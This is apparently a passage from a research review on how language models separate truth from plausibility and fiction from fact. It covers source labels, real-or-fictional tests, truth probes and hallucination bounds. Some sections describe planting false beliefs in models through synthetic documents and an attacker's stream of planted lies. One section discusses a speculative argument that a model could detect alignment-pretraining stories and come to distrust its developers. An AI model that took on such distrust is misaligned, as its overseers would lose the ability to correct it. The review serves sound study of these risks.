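Most of these benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at rejecting falsehoods. In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) measured truthfulness more directly. They used a small language model to label each web document by source, type of content and how long its information was likely to stay valid, with separate content labels for fictional and non-fictional narrative. They then continued training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on the labelled text and tested it on TruthfulQA with different labels in front of the questions.

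With no label, the model scored 36.6 per cent on TruthfulQA. Labels for personal or community opinion on social media sites lowered the score to about 35 per cent, an academic label raised it to 37.9, and a label for an official FAQ page raised it to 40.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned how source type relates to factual reliability. The pattern suggests this, but the test is short enough that chance could account for differences of a point or two. The FAQ label, which helped most, also matches the test's question-and-answer format.

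Even a large difference in scores between labels would show only that the model can imitate different sources. Gao and colleagues found a difference on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Their model scored 60.9 per cent when the address of a trivia website came before each question, 53.6 per cent with the address of the message board 4chan, and 54.7 per cent with no address. A model that gives worse answers after seeing 4chan's address has learned what 4chan is like, but it may still have absorbed claims from 4chan as readily as claims from anywhere else, and use them when no address is present. Without a label, the model trained by Li and colleagues scored only 0.3 points higher than before the extra training.

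Newer and larger models also seem to make little use of what they have learned about sources' reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers in response to different sources. The models' own ratings of the sources were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with independent reliability ratings. But how far the models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with a source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones and at defending correct answers, but no better at taking account of reliability.

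We might expect training that rewards usefulness to produce a preference for popular sources, because other text is more likely to repeat what they publish. The study doesn't show that this is the cause. *The SMeL Test* is somewhat more encouraging, since the order in which models favoured sources was close to its creators' view of the sources' quality, although the task was still difficult for the models.

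The tag experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot separate usefulness from truth either. The string "xyz" refers to nobody outside the data, so a definition was correct only if it agreed with the answers. If believers in a conspiracy theory wrote most of the answers in a real corpus, the same process would favour sources that agreed with those answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

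Having a model learn most from the text that surprises it would not solve the problem. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on a stream of claims, 30 per cent of which an attacker had planted. A system guided only by surprise absorbed nearly all the lies about facts the model already knew, because those lies conflicted with what the model expected. A judge that was right 90 per cent of the time cut the share of such lies that the models believed to between 16 and 19 per cent, but a model that relies on an outside judge has not learned to tell true from false for itself.

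### Might models discount machine-written text?

If models learn which documents are useful, they might also learn to discount documents that developers write for them. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post that describes itself as speculative, raises this concern about a safety technique. Developers generate large numbers of stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems and add them to the pretraining text, hoping that the model will behave the same way. The post argues that a capable model could recognise these documents as artificial, since nothing else in the corpus refers to them, and treat them differently from real ones. It also suggests that the model could adopt the character of someone whose creators had lied to them, and come to distrust its developers.

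One commenter replied that no empirical evidence supported this, and cited Slocum and colleagues' result on sources. The commenter also thought developers didn't need to deceive the model, because they could say that the stories were synthetic and explain why they had written them. In the same study, explicit warnings did little to weaken belief in plausible claims, which gives this suggestion some support.

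The post's author answered that the experiments were far too small to settle the question. Slocum and colleagues finetuned on about 20 million tokens of synthetic text and Krasheninnikov and colleagues on perhaps 2 million, whereas one project on this technique used 11 billion in pretraining. The author added that Llama represented the most blatant implanted falsehoods differently from real knowledge. A larger model with more detailed knowledge of the world might do the same with subtler falsehoods.

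Another commenter doubted that a model would single out these documents, because developers already use synthetic text for many purposes and practical limits on data and computing shape every training set. The model would therefore have no natural baseline that made the stories look suspicious. The commenter added that to resent the documents, the model would also have to understand its own situation during pretraining or remember them in detail later. The author replied that pretraining could leave real and synthetic documents with different internal representations, and that the assistant character formed in post-training might draw on that difference.

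It is much more plausible that a model would discount artificial documents than resent them, but recognising a document as artificial would not be enough to make the model discount it. In the tag experiment, the model discounted definitions because they conflicted with other data, not because their tag looked strange, since an unfamiliar tag did surprisingly well. In billions of tokens of consistent stories, each story would help the model predict the others, so training could reward learning from them. Discounting should be more likely if the stories contradict what the rest of the corpus shows about how AI systems behave.

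## How does a model represent that something is fictional?

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, explicit warnings did little to stop models from absorbing plausible false claims in synthetic documents. Few novels carry such warnings, yet an ordinary language model can usually identify Hogwarts as fictional. It must have learned this from other cues, some in the prose and some in other training text about the name. Neither kind of cue guarantees that the model will keep invented claims out of its answers.

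### Fiction as a style

Ordinary novels are easy to recognise from their words. Qureshi, Ranjan and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Approach to Classify Fictional and Non-Fictional Genres*, gave a basic classifier nineteen measurements of texts from the Brown corpus, a sample of American print from 1961. The ratios of adverbs to adjectives and of adjectives to pronouns together worked about as well as all nineteen. Novelists describe what people do, as in "She turned slowly and looked at him again", which has two pronouns, two adverbs and no adjectives. "The annual federal budget includes large new grants" has four adjectives and no pronouns or adverbs.

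Such patterns help a language model predict the next word, but they indicate that a text tells a story, not that the story is made up. A memoir full of remembered scenes could look like a novel by these ratios, while a hoax such as "Jimmy's World" can read like ordinary reporting.

Fiction can also borrow the style of non-fiction. To build the dataset in *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, expand each into an outline of people and places, and then write it up as news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts, social media feeds and corporate documents. They used prompts that steered it away from science fiction and fantasy. The texts read like ordinary web text but describe things that never happened, so a classifier that relies on style should classify most of them as non-fiction.

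### Asking whether a thing is real

Knowledge about the thing itself could help where style fails. The test that Nutter and colleagues devised, in which a model completes "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", has become a common way to measure it. Sutradhar and Roger use a version with 96 entities. Half belong to pairs that match a famous fiction with something real of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The other half match a newly coined name with a real one, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine, or the "Ondari River" with the Irrawaddy. For each entity e they compute

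p(e) = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)],

where the probabilities on the right are those of the next word. If "real" gets 0.03 and "fictional" gets 0.27, p(e) is 0.1, however the model divides the remaining 0.7 among other words. They average over three wordings and three system prompts. The separation score is the mean p(e) of the real entities minus the mean p(e) of the fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model doesn't distinguish them at all.

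They then applied the test to 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each finetuned on 10,000 synthetic documents about a single false claim:

| Fictional entities | Finetuning | p(e), real | p(e), fictional | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | None | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | One false claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Newly coined | None | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly coined | One false claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

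The finetuned models were as confident as before that olivine and the Irrawaddy exist, and they still mostly classified Hogwarts as fictional. The original model almost always classified names it had not seen in training as fictional, but the finetuned models gave "real" about a third of the probability for these names. A separation score alone would not have shown this change, because the score also falls when a model becomes less confident that real things exist.

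A likely reason is that synthetic documents contain confident statements about things unfamiliar to the model. To predict them well, the model has to stop treating an unfamiliar name as a sign of invention, and this change then extends to other unfamiliar names. Training with the "facts" tag, which puts each document's claim in the prompt, did less damage and left separation on coined names at 0.842. Similarly, Nutter and colleagues found that putting a fixed tag before every training document cut the average probability that a coined entity was real from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent in Qwen3-14B. The tag also reduced the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach.

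### Where the distinction breaks

Finetuning can make a model more likely to treat even famous fictional characters as real. Nutter and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-14B on sets of documents about an AI system from an invented company, Nexus Research. Each set gave the system a particular quirk, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. Separation between real and invented entities fell from 87.4 to 31.4 on their scale of 0 to 100, and the probability the model assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent. With documents about false facts instead, separation fell only to 67.4, so the amount of drift depends heavily on the documents.

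It also depends on when the training happens. Nutter and colleagues suspected that the documents were disturbing something that post-training had put in place. To test this, they trained on the documents starting from the base model, recorded the resulting change in the weights, and added that change to the finished assistant:

θ(grafted) = θ(assistant) + Δ(documents, learned on the base model).

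They call this grafting. The grafted Qwen model had a separation of 69.7, and was at least as confident as the directly trained model that Nexus Research existed. OLMo-3-32B allows a cleaner comparison because its developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. The unmodified OLMo assistant had a separation of 72.1. With a weight change learned before any post-training, its separation was 69.5, and with changes learned at later stages it was between 41.8 and 48.7.

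They also ran the full sequence on Qwen3-14B, with the documents first and a small post-training run afterwards. The resulting model treated Nexus Research as real but rated coined names only 5 points more real than a control model did. So a model can learn that one invented company exists without becoming much more likely to accept other inventions. If that result holds for larger post-training runs, much of the damage in the table above comes from finetuning a finished assistant, and we shouldn't assume that fiction in pretraining data has the same effect. The drift also appeared in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, though this was a single run with one set of documents.

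### What the real-or-fictional test measures

Unmodified models score high partly because of how the test's wordings were chosen. Nutter and colleagues tried fifteen wordings and kept the seven on which the original models separated real from fictional entities by more than 50 points. The separation was zero with the opening "In truth, X is", followed by "real" or "not real", and under 5 points when the models were asked whether X came from fiction or from the real world. Changing the wording presumably did not reduce what the models had learned about Sherlock Holmes. The test is therefore good for comparing a model before and after training, but much weaker as a measure of how well any model has learned what exists.

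In four of the seven wordings, the two answer words together also typically got less than 5 per cent of Qwen3-14B's probability, so they often account for little of what the model would say. As a check, Nutter and colleagues had the models write out replies and another model judge them. The two methods agreed closely on which models had drifted more (a correlation of 0.97), but the written replies showed less belief in famous fictions than the probabilities did.

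After direct finetuning on the documents, about two-thirds of Llama-3.3-70B's written replies about coined entities took no position on whether they existed. This is arguably the best reply for a name like "Fenroth Harbor", because nobody has written a story about it and a model that has never seen the name can't rule out a small harbour somewhere. A forced choice between "real" and "fictional" hides this caution or counts it as an error. It also fails to distinguish knowing that someone invented a thing from knowing nothing about it.

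Internal measurements suggest the same thing. Nutter and colleagues applied truth probes to statements that various things exist. In the unmodified Qwen3-14B, real entities averaged 76 per cent and invented ones 45 per cent, close to undecided. After direct finetuning, the figures were 60 and 50. The probes suggest that the model mainly lost confidence in real things, whereas the question test on the same models showed it accepting invented ones. At least one of the two tests is therefore measuring something besides belief in existence.

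### Six ways to read it, and little control

Even when a model's activations clearly distinguish real things from invented ones, the model may not act on the difference. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fifty questions about places, people and discoveries that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and fifty matched questions about real ones. They read the distinction from the network in six ways:

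| What they read | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, with a linear probe | From layer 5 | AUC 1.000 |
| The output of one attention head | Layer 9 | AUC 1.000 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | Layer 25 | AUC 0.913 |
| One neuron | Layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One feature from a learned dictionary of activations | Layer 22 | Active for 88% of fakes and no real entities |
| Length of the vector that encodes the name | Input | 83% accuracy |

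(AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random fake above a random real entity, so guessing scores 0.5.)

In the last row, the network has not computed anything yet, so the vector's length can't depend on any information the model has stored about Norlandia. It probably reflects how often the pieces of the name occurred in training. The attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the signal tracks how much the model has learned about an entity, not simply whether the entity exists. A model that relied on this signal alone would be more likely to treat a statement about Nauru's capital as fiction than one about Narnia's, because Narnia is more familiar.

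Gemma nonetheless made up an answer to about 70 per cent of the questions about fake entities. Manipulating the internal signals associated with fake entities mostly failed to make it decline more often. Amplifying the dictionary feature up to fifty times did not increase refusals, nor did switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished fake entities from real ones. Adding the average difference between fake and real activations made the model refuse less often.

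Galeone and colleagues describe the problem as an angle between two directions, one for detecting fakes and one for refusing. They built both from the weights that turn activations into words. The detecting direction favours openings such as "Unfortunately", and the refusing direction favours openings such as "cannot". The cosine between them was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, so moving the activations by 1 along the detecting direction moves them only 0.12 along the refusing one. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so these two are only slightly related.

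Pushing along the detecting direction still reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. A mixture worked on a harder set of questions. Galeone and colleagues turned the detecting direction 15 degrees towards refusal,

d = cos 15° · d(detect) + sin 15° · d(refuse, the part at right angles to d(detect)),

which is 0.97 of the first and 0.26 of the second. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for subtler inventions, such as a plausible treaty, at the cost of one wrong refusal among 55 real questions.

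But the angle does not explain why Gemma fabricates. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had nearly the same angle (cosine 0.20) and refused to answer about every fake entity, while Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion refused about 40 per cent of the time. Llama must connect knowing to refusing in a way that these directions do not capture. The study is good evidence that a model can recognise a fake entity without refusing to answer about it. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in current assistants, because it used only a few dozen questions per condition and models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

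A "fiction" signal also need not look the same in every model. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a closely matched one and translates the difference into the words it makes more likely. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights all made the same distinction, but their top ten words for it hardly overlapped. A list of words read from one model's response to invented names may therefore be a poor guide to another model's.

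### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

If familiarity is the signal, then statements about Bikini Bottom and statements about Norminsk should affect a model differently, even though neither place exists. Dies and colleagues tested this in 21 open models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They asked how far a model's judgments of ordinary true statements change when it has to treat one kind of invented statement as true. Their measure is the retraction rate:

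retraction rate = true statements no longer judged true / true statements judged true at first.

The researchers made the change in two ways. To test the model's internal state, they trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained it. To test the model's behaviour, they put 100 invented statements in the prompt and asked it whether a true statement, such as that Surat is in India, was true, false or neither.

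An early version of the study, from 2025, reported that unfamiliar inventions flipped up to 40 per cent of the probes' truth judgments, while familiar fiction flipped at most 8.2 per cent. The current version, which includes more models, no longer supports a contrast of that size. The probes' median retraction rates are now under 8 per cent in every domain for both kinds of statement, and which kind has the higher rate varies. Inside the network, true statements seem to stay together whichever inventions the researchers group with them.

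In this comparison, the unfamiliar or fictional statements appeared in the prompt, before the question. After unfamiliar statements, models typically retracted 51 to 53 per cent of true statements about cities and 49 to 67 per cent of true word definitions. After familiar fiction, they typically retracted 17 to 27 per cent and 29 to 34 per cent, respectively. In both domains, the lower figure for fiction came from statements that are true within their stories, and the higher figure came from a set that also included statements false within them. The pattern was weaker for medicines.

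Dies and colleagues gave one set of coined names the same letter patterns as the fictional names to rule out spelling as the explanation. They estimated a statement's familiarity from the probability each model gave to its key word. True statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false, fictional and coined ones. So a false claim about a real city tends to be more familiar to a model than a correct claim about Bikini Bottom. Familiarity can help a model detect when a statement is about something new to it, but it is a poor guide to which claims about familiar things are true.

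The prompt results could also reflect the model's guess about which answer is expected, rather than a change in belief. After a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk, a model might treat the whole exercise as being about nonsense and answer "neither true nor false", which the retraction rate counts as a lost belief. Familiar fiction would cause less confusion because the model can usually recognise its source and set it aside. On this reading, the protection comes from recognising the source rather than from familiarity itself. Testing this would require invented names that are familiar to the model but that it cannot link to a source.

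Many of the statements that models retracted involved rare words such as "nard", or names with two meanings, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. Models seem most likely to retract a statement when they had little data to learn it from or had learned competing information.

### Answering questions about inventions

Gemma's invented capitals show that a model can detect a fake and answer anyway. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same behaviour in the commercial models of its time. One model made up a concept, in physics for example, and wrote a multiple-choice question about it for another model to answer. Models chose the answer that the first model had marked as correct 54 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing among four options. When asked directly whether such a concept existed, models could often tell that it didn't.

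A person asked to pick the most likely property of an imaginary particle can do better than chance by choosing the option that sounds most like physics, without believing the particle exists. The experiment shows that a model's correct answer similarly tells us little about whether it takes the subject to be real. It also shows that asking about a subject doesn't automatically make the model check whether the subject exists, as asking directly would. Someone who asks an assistant how a made-up drug interacts with alcohol may therefore get a fluent answer even though the drug doesn't exist.

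This kind of guessing makes it hard to tell what a model learned from a particular text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o their questions about invented events twice, once with the supporting document and once without. They measured accuracy only on questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document. They then continued training Llama and Gemma base models on a mixture in which about 5 per cent of the examples were invented documents and the rest were ordinary web text.

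The models got better at answering questions about the invented events. They improved least when trained on bare outlines listing each event's people, places and facts, and more when trained on the varied documents. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that variety helps an implanted claim to spread. It also means that models most easily learn the most lifelike fiction, which has many accounts of one event in different styles. When invented text made up half or all of each batch, the models seemed only to memorise it word for word.

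Kirchenbauer and colleagues report signs that the models relied on general features of the invented data rather than on the particular facts, so some of the improvement may not reflect knowledge of the events. A model that has read many of these documents might learn what sort of name or number their author tends to choose, which would help it answer multiple-choice questions about events it had never read about.

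A correct answer doesn't show whether a model represents the event as real. Still, the models had no obvious sign that it was fictional. The prose looks like news, and the researchers designed the events not to overlap with anything the models already knew, so there was nothing to contradict them. The names are unfamiliar at first but become less so with each document. The only other clue is that no other page on the web mentions an event that supposedly made the news. A reader with a search engine would find that suspicious, but a model trained to predict the text in front of it gets no direct penalty for missing it.

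## Do models track truth or plausibility?

Most tests of factual knowledge can't show whether a model tracks truth or plausibility, meaning how well a claim fits what the model has learned. They compare statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", where the true one is also the more plausible, so a model could pass by tracking either property. Truth and plausibility differ in claims such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false but sounds right because Sydney is the country's largest city, and "Australia is wider than the Moon", which is true but sounds wrong. They also differ when an invented news story fits everything the model has learned or a report of a real event clashes with it.

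A model can judge truth only by what it has learned, so whether it tracks truth or plausibility depends on which evidence decides its answer. For example, a model that has learned that Australia is about 4,000 kilometres wide and that the Moon's diameter is about 3,500 kilometres has specific evidence that Australia is wider than the Moon. If it still rejects that claim because moons are usually bigger than countries, it is going by plausibility.

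### Finding a truth direction

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, is one of two 2023 papers that set the pattern for later work. Azaria and Mitchell collected simple true and false statements on six topics, including cities and animals. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each statement and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the statement was true.

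Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, showed that a much simpler method works. They averaged the activations for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

w = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false).

If the activations had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (4, 1) and false ones (2, 1), then w would be (2, 0). The probe would score a new statement by its first number alone. Marks and Tegmark also shifted a model's activations along w, which changed how the model judged statements.

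In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that such a probe may have found something that only correlates with truth. People who write test statements choose facts they can check, so the true ones are usually widely believed and often repeated. A probe that detected whether a statement is widely believed would score just as well. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of their training statements.

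### Negation, sums and new topics

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced the failure on negation to a model's early layers. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on such statements. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

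A probe with no information would score 0.5, so these probes were detecting something whose relation to truth reverses under negation. They may have been detecting whether the city and country are associated, as they are in the false statement "Paris is not in France" but not in the true statement "Paris is not in Australia".

Deeper in the network, the same training produced probes that worked on both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, while a direction that does not reverse explained about 10 per cent. The two were equal at layer 12, and the non-reversing direction dominated in later layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had suggested that failure under negation depends more on the model than on the probe. A probe's failure on negated statements is therefore a good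 argument against that probe, but not against the existence of a truth direction.

Poulis and colleagues found more striking evidence of generality when they trained a probe only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and then applied it to statements about cities. Its average AUC at layer 25 was 0.96, so the probe's direction cannot simply encode geography. It could still encode plausibility, because 52 is both the correct answer and the one a competent model predicts.

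Familiarity is little help in judging statements that require counting. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" sounds no more natural than the same sentence with "3". A probe trained on a two-city version of this task scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about the correct count, but not along the direction that worked for easier statements. These models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

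### True in which setting?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true in Tolkien's story but not in the real world. A probe that classes this sentence as true, along with facts about boiling water, is tracking whether a statement is correct in the setting it implies. It would be a poor way to keep invented people out of answers about the real world.

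A direction in a model's activations can also track whether a sentence agrees with the text before it. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) reports a direction that marks sentences unsupported by the preceding passage, such as one in which a character described as bald goes for a haircut. This direction would mark even an accurate statement about the world if the preceding passage contradicted it.

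Probes did much worse when a model changed its answer to please someone. Ying and colleagues asked science questions, then repeated them after a biography in which a user claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction detected switches to the user's answer with an AUC of 0.62 in the finished 70-billion-parameter assistant and 0.74 in its base model. A probe that partly tracked how well an answer fits the conversation would have this weakness, because the user's opinion improves the fit without making the answer any truer. But the model may sometimes have changed its estimate for a good reason, since an expert's opinion is evidence.

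Training on all the datasets together did produce a probe that worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. Their measurements also show why comparing directions by their angle can mislead. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 5) and another has (1, −5). The ordinary cosine between them is −24/26, or about −0.92, so they seem almost opposite. But if the second activation never varies, both probes rank every statement in the same order. The researchers therefore weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

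cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations. This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Nearly perpendicular probes are therefore weak evidence that a model has several separate notions of truth.

The specialised directions seem to matter more to a model's answers than the general direction does. Ying and colleagues found that pushing an 8-billion-parameter model along most of the specialised directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing it along the general direction slightly reduced that preference.

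### Unfamiliar wording and a comparison on nine datasets

Rewording a statement should not change whether it is true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)),

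which is 20 if the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated the original simple statements with an AUC of at least 0.96, but separation declined as perplexity rose. The decline appeared in every model family and dataset they tested, even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

The decline means that the activations themselves separate true from false less clearly when the wording is unusual. It isn't just the result of testing the probes on unfamiliar wording, because Haller and colleagues retrained them on each altered version. The decline doesn't show that the model mistakes unusual wording for falsehood, because the true and false statements in each version were altered in the same way. A person would also find a statement harder to judge if typos made its names unreadable.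 Translation into French is more worrying, because it leaves the claim clear.

A broader comparison used nine datasets, including claims from real fact-checks, claims about obscure entities and claims in 25 languages. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, trained every probe on a single dataset of claims and tested how well it worked elsewhere. These are averages over three open models of up to 8 billion parameters, except for the last row:

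| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.688 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's method | 0.680 |
| Marks and Tegmark's method | 0.678 |
| Asking the model for a judgement | 0.720 |
| A new probe that combines several middle layers | 0.733 |
| Asking the model, with web search results | 0.775 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, without search | 0.840 |

The probability of a sentence is a crude measure of plausibility, yet on average it did as well as either of the probes from 2023. This is stronger evidence for the sceptics than any single failure on negation. The new probe beat sentence probability by 4.5 points on average, and by 6.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, so activations carry information about truth that sentence probability doesn't capture. Sentence probability also did poorly on the least popular entities, where a model has little information beyond the kind of thing people usually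 write.

Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that success on the most familiar datasets, such as simple statements about cities, may overstate progress. Researchers have designed so many probes around these datasets that nearly every method works on them. GPT-4.1's score suggests that the limits of small models account for many of the remaining errors, though a model's written judgements don't show how it represents truth internally.

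### How much word statistics can explain

Researchers have also decoded the locations of cities, the dates of historical figures and the emotions of characters from language models, and have often taken this as evidence that the models contain a picture of the world. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated such studies with static word vectors, which are much simpler than language models. Each is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. Barenholtz represented a name or sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, so no network processed the text and word order had no effect.

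On a large set of places, these averages explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 88 per cent for Llama 2 7B. When Barenholtz gave each Wikipedia entry its own static vector, so that places with the same name no longer shared one, the static vectors explained 79 per cent. The results depend on words that have little to do with maps. Names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while names of places farther west have vectors closer to those of American universities.

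A probe can therefore recover a property of the world from which words appear together. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding is not enough to show that language models have world models, but does not conclude that they lack them. Llama's answers were more precise, although much of its advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of a place's true country would explain about 96 per cent of the variation.

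Barenholtz did not test truth, and averaged word vectors could not explain most truth probes. Swapping the countries in two true statements makes both false but leaves the total of their averaged vectors unchanged, so a linear probe on the averages could not separate the true statements from the false ones. Normalisation removed the same obstacle in the small network of Ravfogel and colleagues. If a linear probe separates such statements in a language model, the network must have combined the words in some way. But the result may be a measure of how strongly the words are associated, which would be closer to plausibility than to truth.

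### From probable to inconceivable

A sentence's plausibility is more than the probability a model gives it. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) gave 35 base models pairs of sentences about events such as a car getting a parking ticket. In one sentence an explorer issued the ticket, which is odd but possible, and in the other a brake issued it, which is impossible. In this type of comparison, the hardest in the study, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, presumably because brakes are more closely related to cars than explorers are. Larger models were often no better than smaller ones.

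Activations distinguish such sentences more reliably. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied four categories of sentence, illustrated by chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences in activations between many matched sentences, one from each category. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along the resulting vector.

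In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability, even on deliberately misleading pairs like those with the explorer and the brake. As one 7-billion-parameter model trained, inconceivable sentences separated from the others first. Probable events then separated from impossible ones, and later from improbable ones. Improbable and impossible events separated last, a distinction that is also difficult for children.

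The vectors also predicted human judgements. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple model to people's answers about whether various events were possible, then tested it on events left out of the fitting. For "clean a cloud", which 5 per cent of people had called possible, the fitted model predicted a probability of 0.09 using vectors from Gemma 2 9B and 0.57 using sentence probability instead. For staying awake for five days, which 53 per cent had called possible, it predicted 0.67 using the vectors.

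These results show that models internally represent how plausible an event is, on a graded scale, which is different from representing whether it happened. People have chilled drinks with snow, even though models rate this as improbable, and an ordinary event may never have taken place. A truth probe trained on easy statements might be measuring plausibility without anyone noticing.

### Why good prediction produces plausible errors

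Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination explains why a well-trained base model makes false statements that look like true ones. They compare writing an answer with the easier task of recognising a valid one. In the recognition test, half the items are valid answers and half are errors drawn at random from a set of plausible alternatives. A language model can take this test by accepting any answer to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. For a single question, its rate of wrong answers when writing then satisfies

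error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and the total probability of those answers in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gives a group of answers too much probability can lower its log loss by giving them less.

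A person's birthday illustrates the bound, with one valid date and 364 plausible errors. A calibrated model that has no information about the person gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date in the recognition test and misclassifies the valid half of the examples, for an error rate of 0.5. It accepts no dates, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997. If the model has to give a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 0.997.

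Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays that appear only once in the training text relies on a statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new, so the number of facts stated only once indicates how many others are missing from the text.

A model can still tell true claims from merely plausible ones when it has enough evidence. The misclassification rate can be low for well-documented facts, and the bound then allows accurate answers. But where evidence is missing, a model that predicts text well must spread its probability over answers of the right kind, and whichever one it writes will look like a fact.

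### False claims of four grades

Slocum and colleagues' implanted claims offer a more controlled way to separate truth from plausibility, because all the claims are false but some are much more believable than others. The researchers sorted 24 claims into four grades and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about one claim at a time. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, they also looked for any sign inside the network that set implanted falsehoods apart:

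| Grade | Example | Could a specially trained probe detect the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before it ends | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
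| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth. Except for the egregious errors, the implanted claims mostly carried over to related tasks, including rough estimates several steps removed from the claim, and mostly persisted when challenged. When the researchers told a model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, belief in the claim fell only slightly.

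Longer reasoning barely helped. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it generate up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning to look for contradictions. In one example, the model's reasoning mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F, but it still concluded with the implanted figure of 450°F. Models rarely changed conclusions they had reached early in their reasoning.

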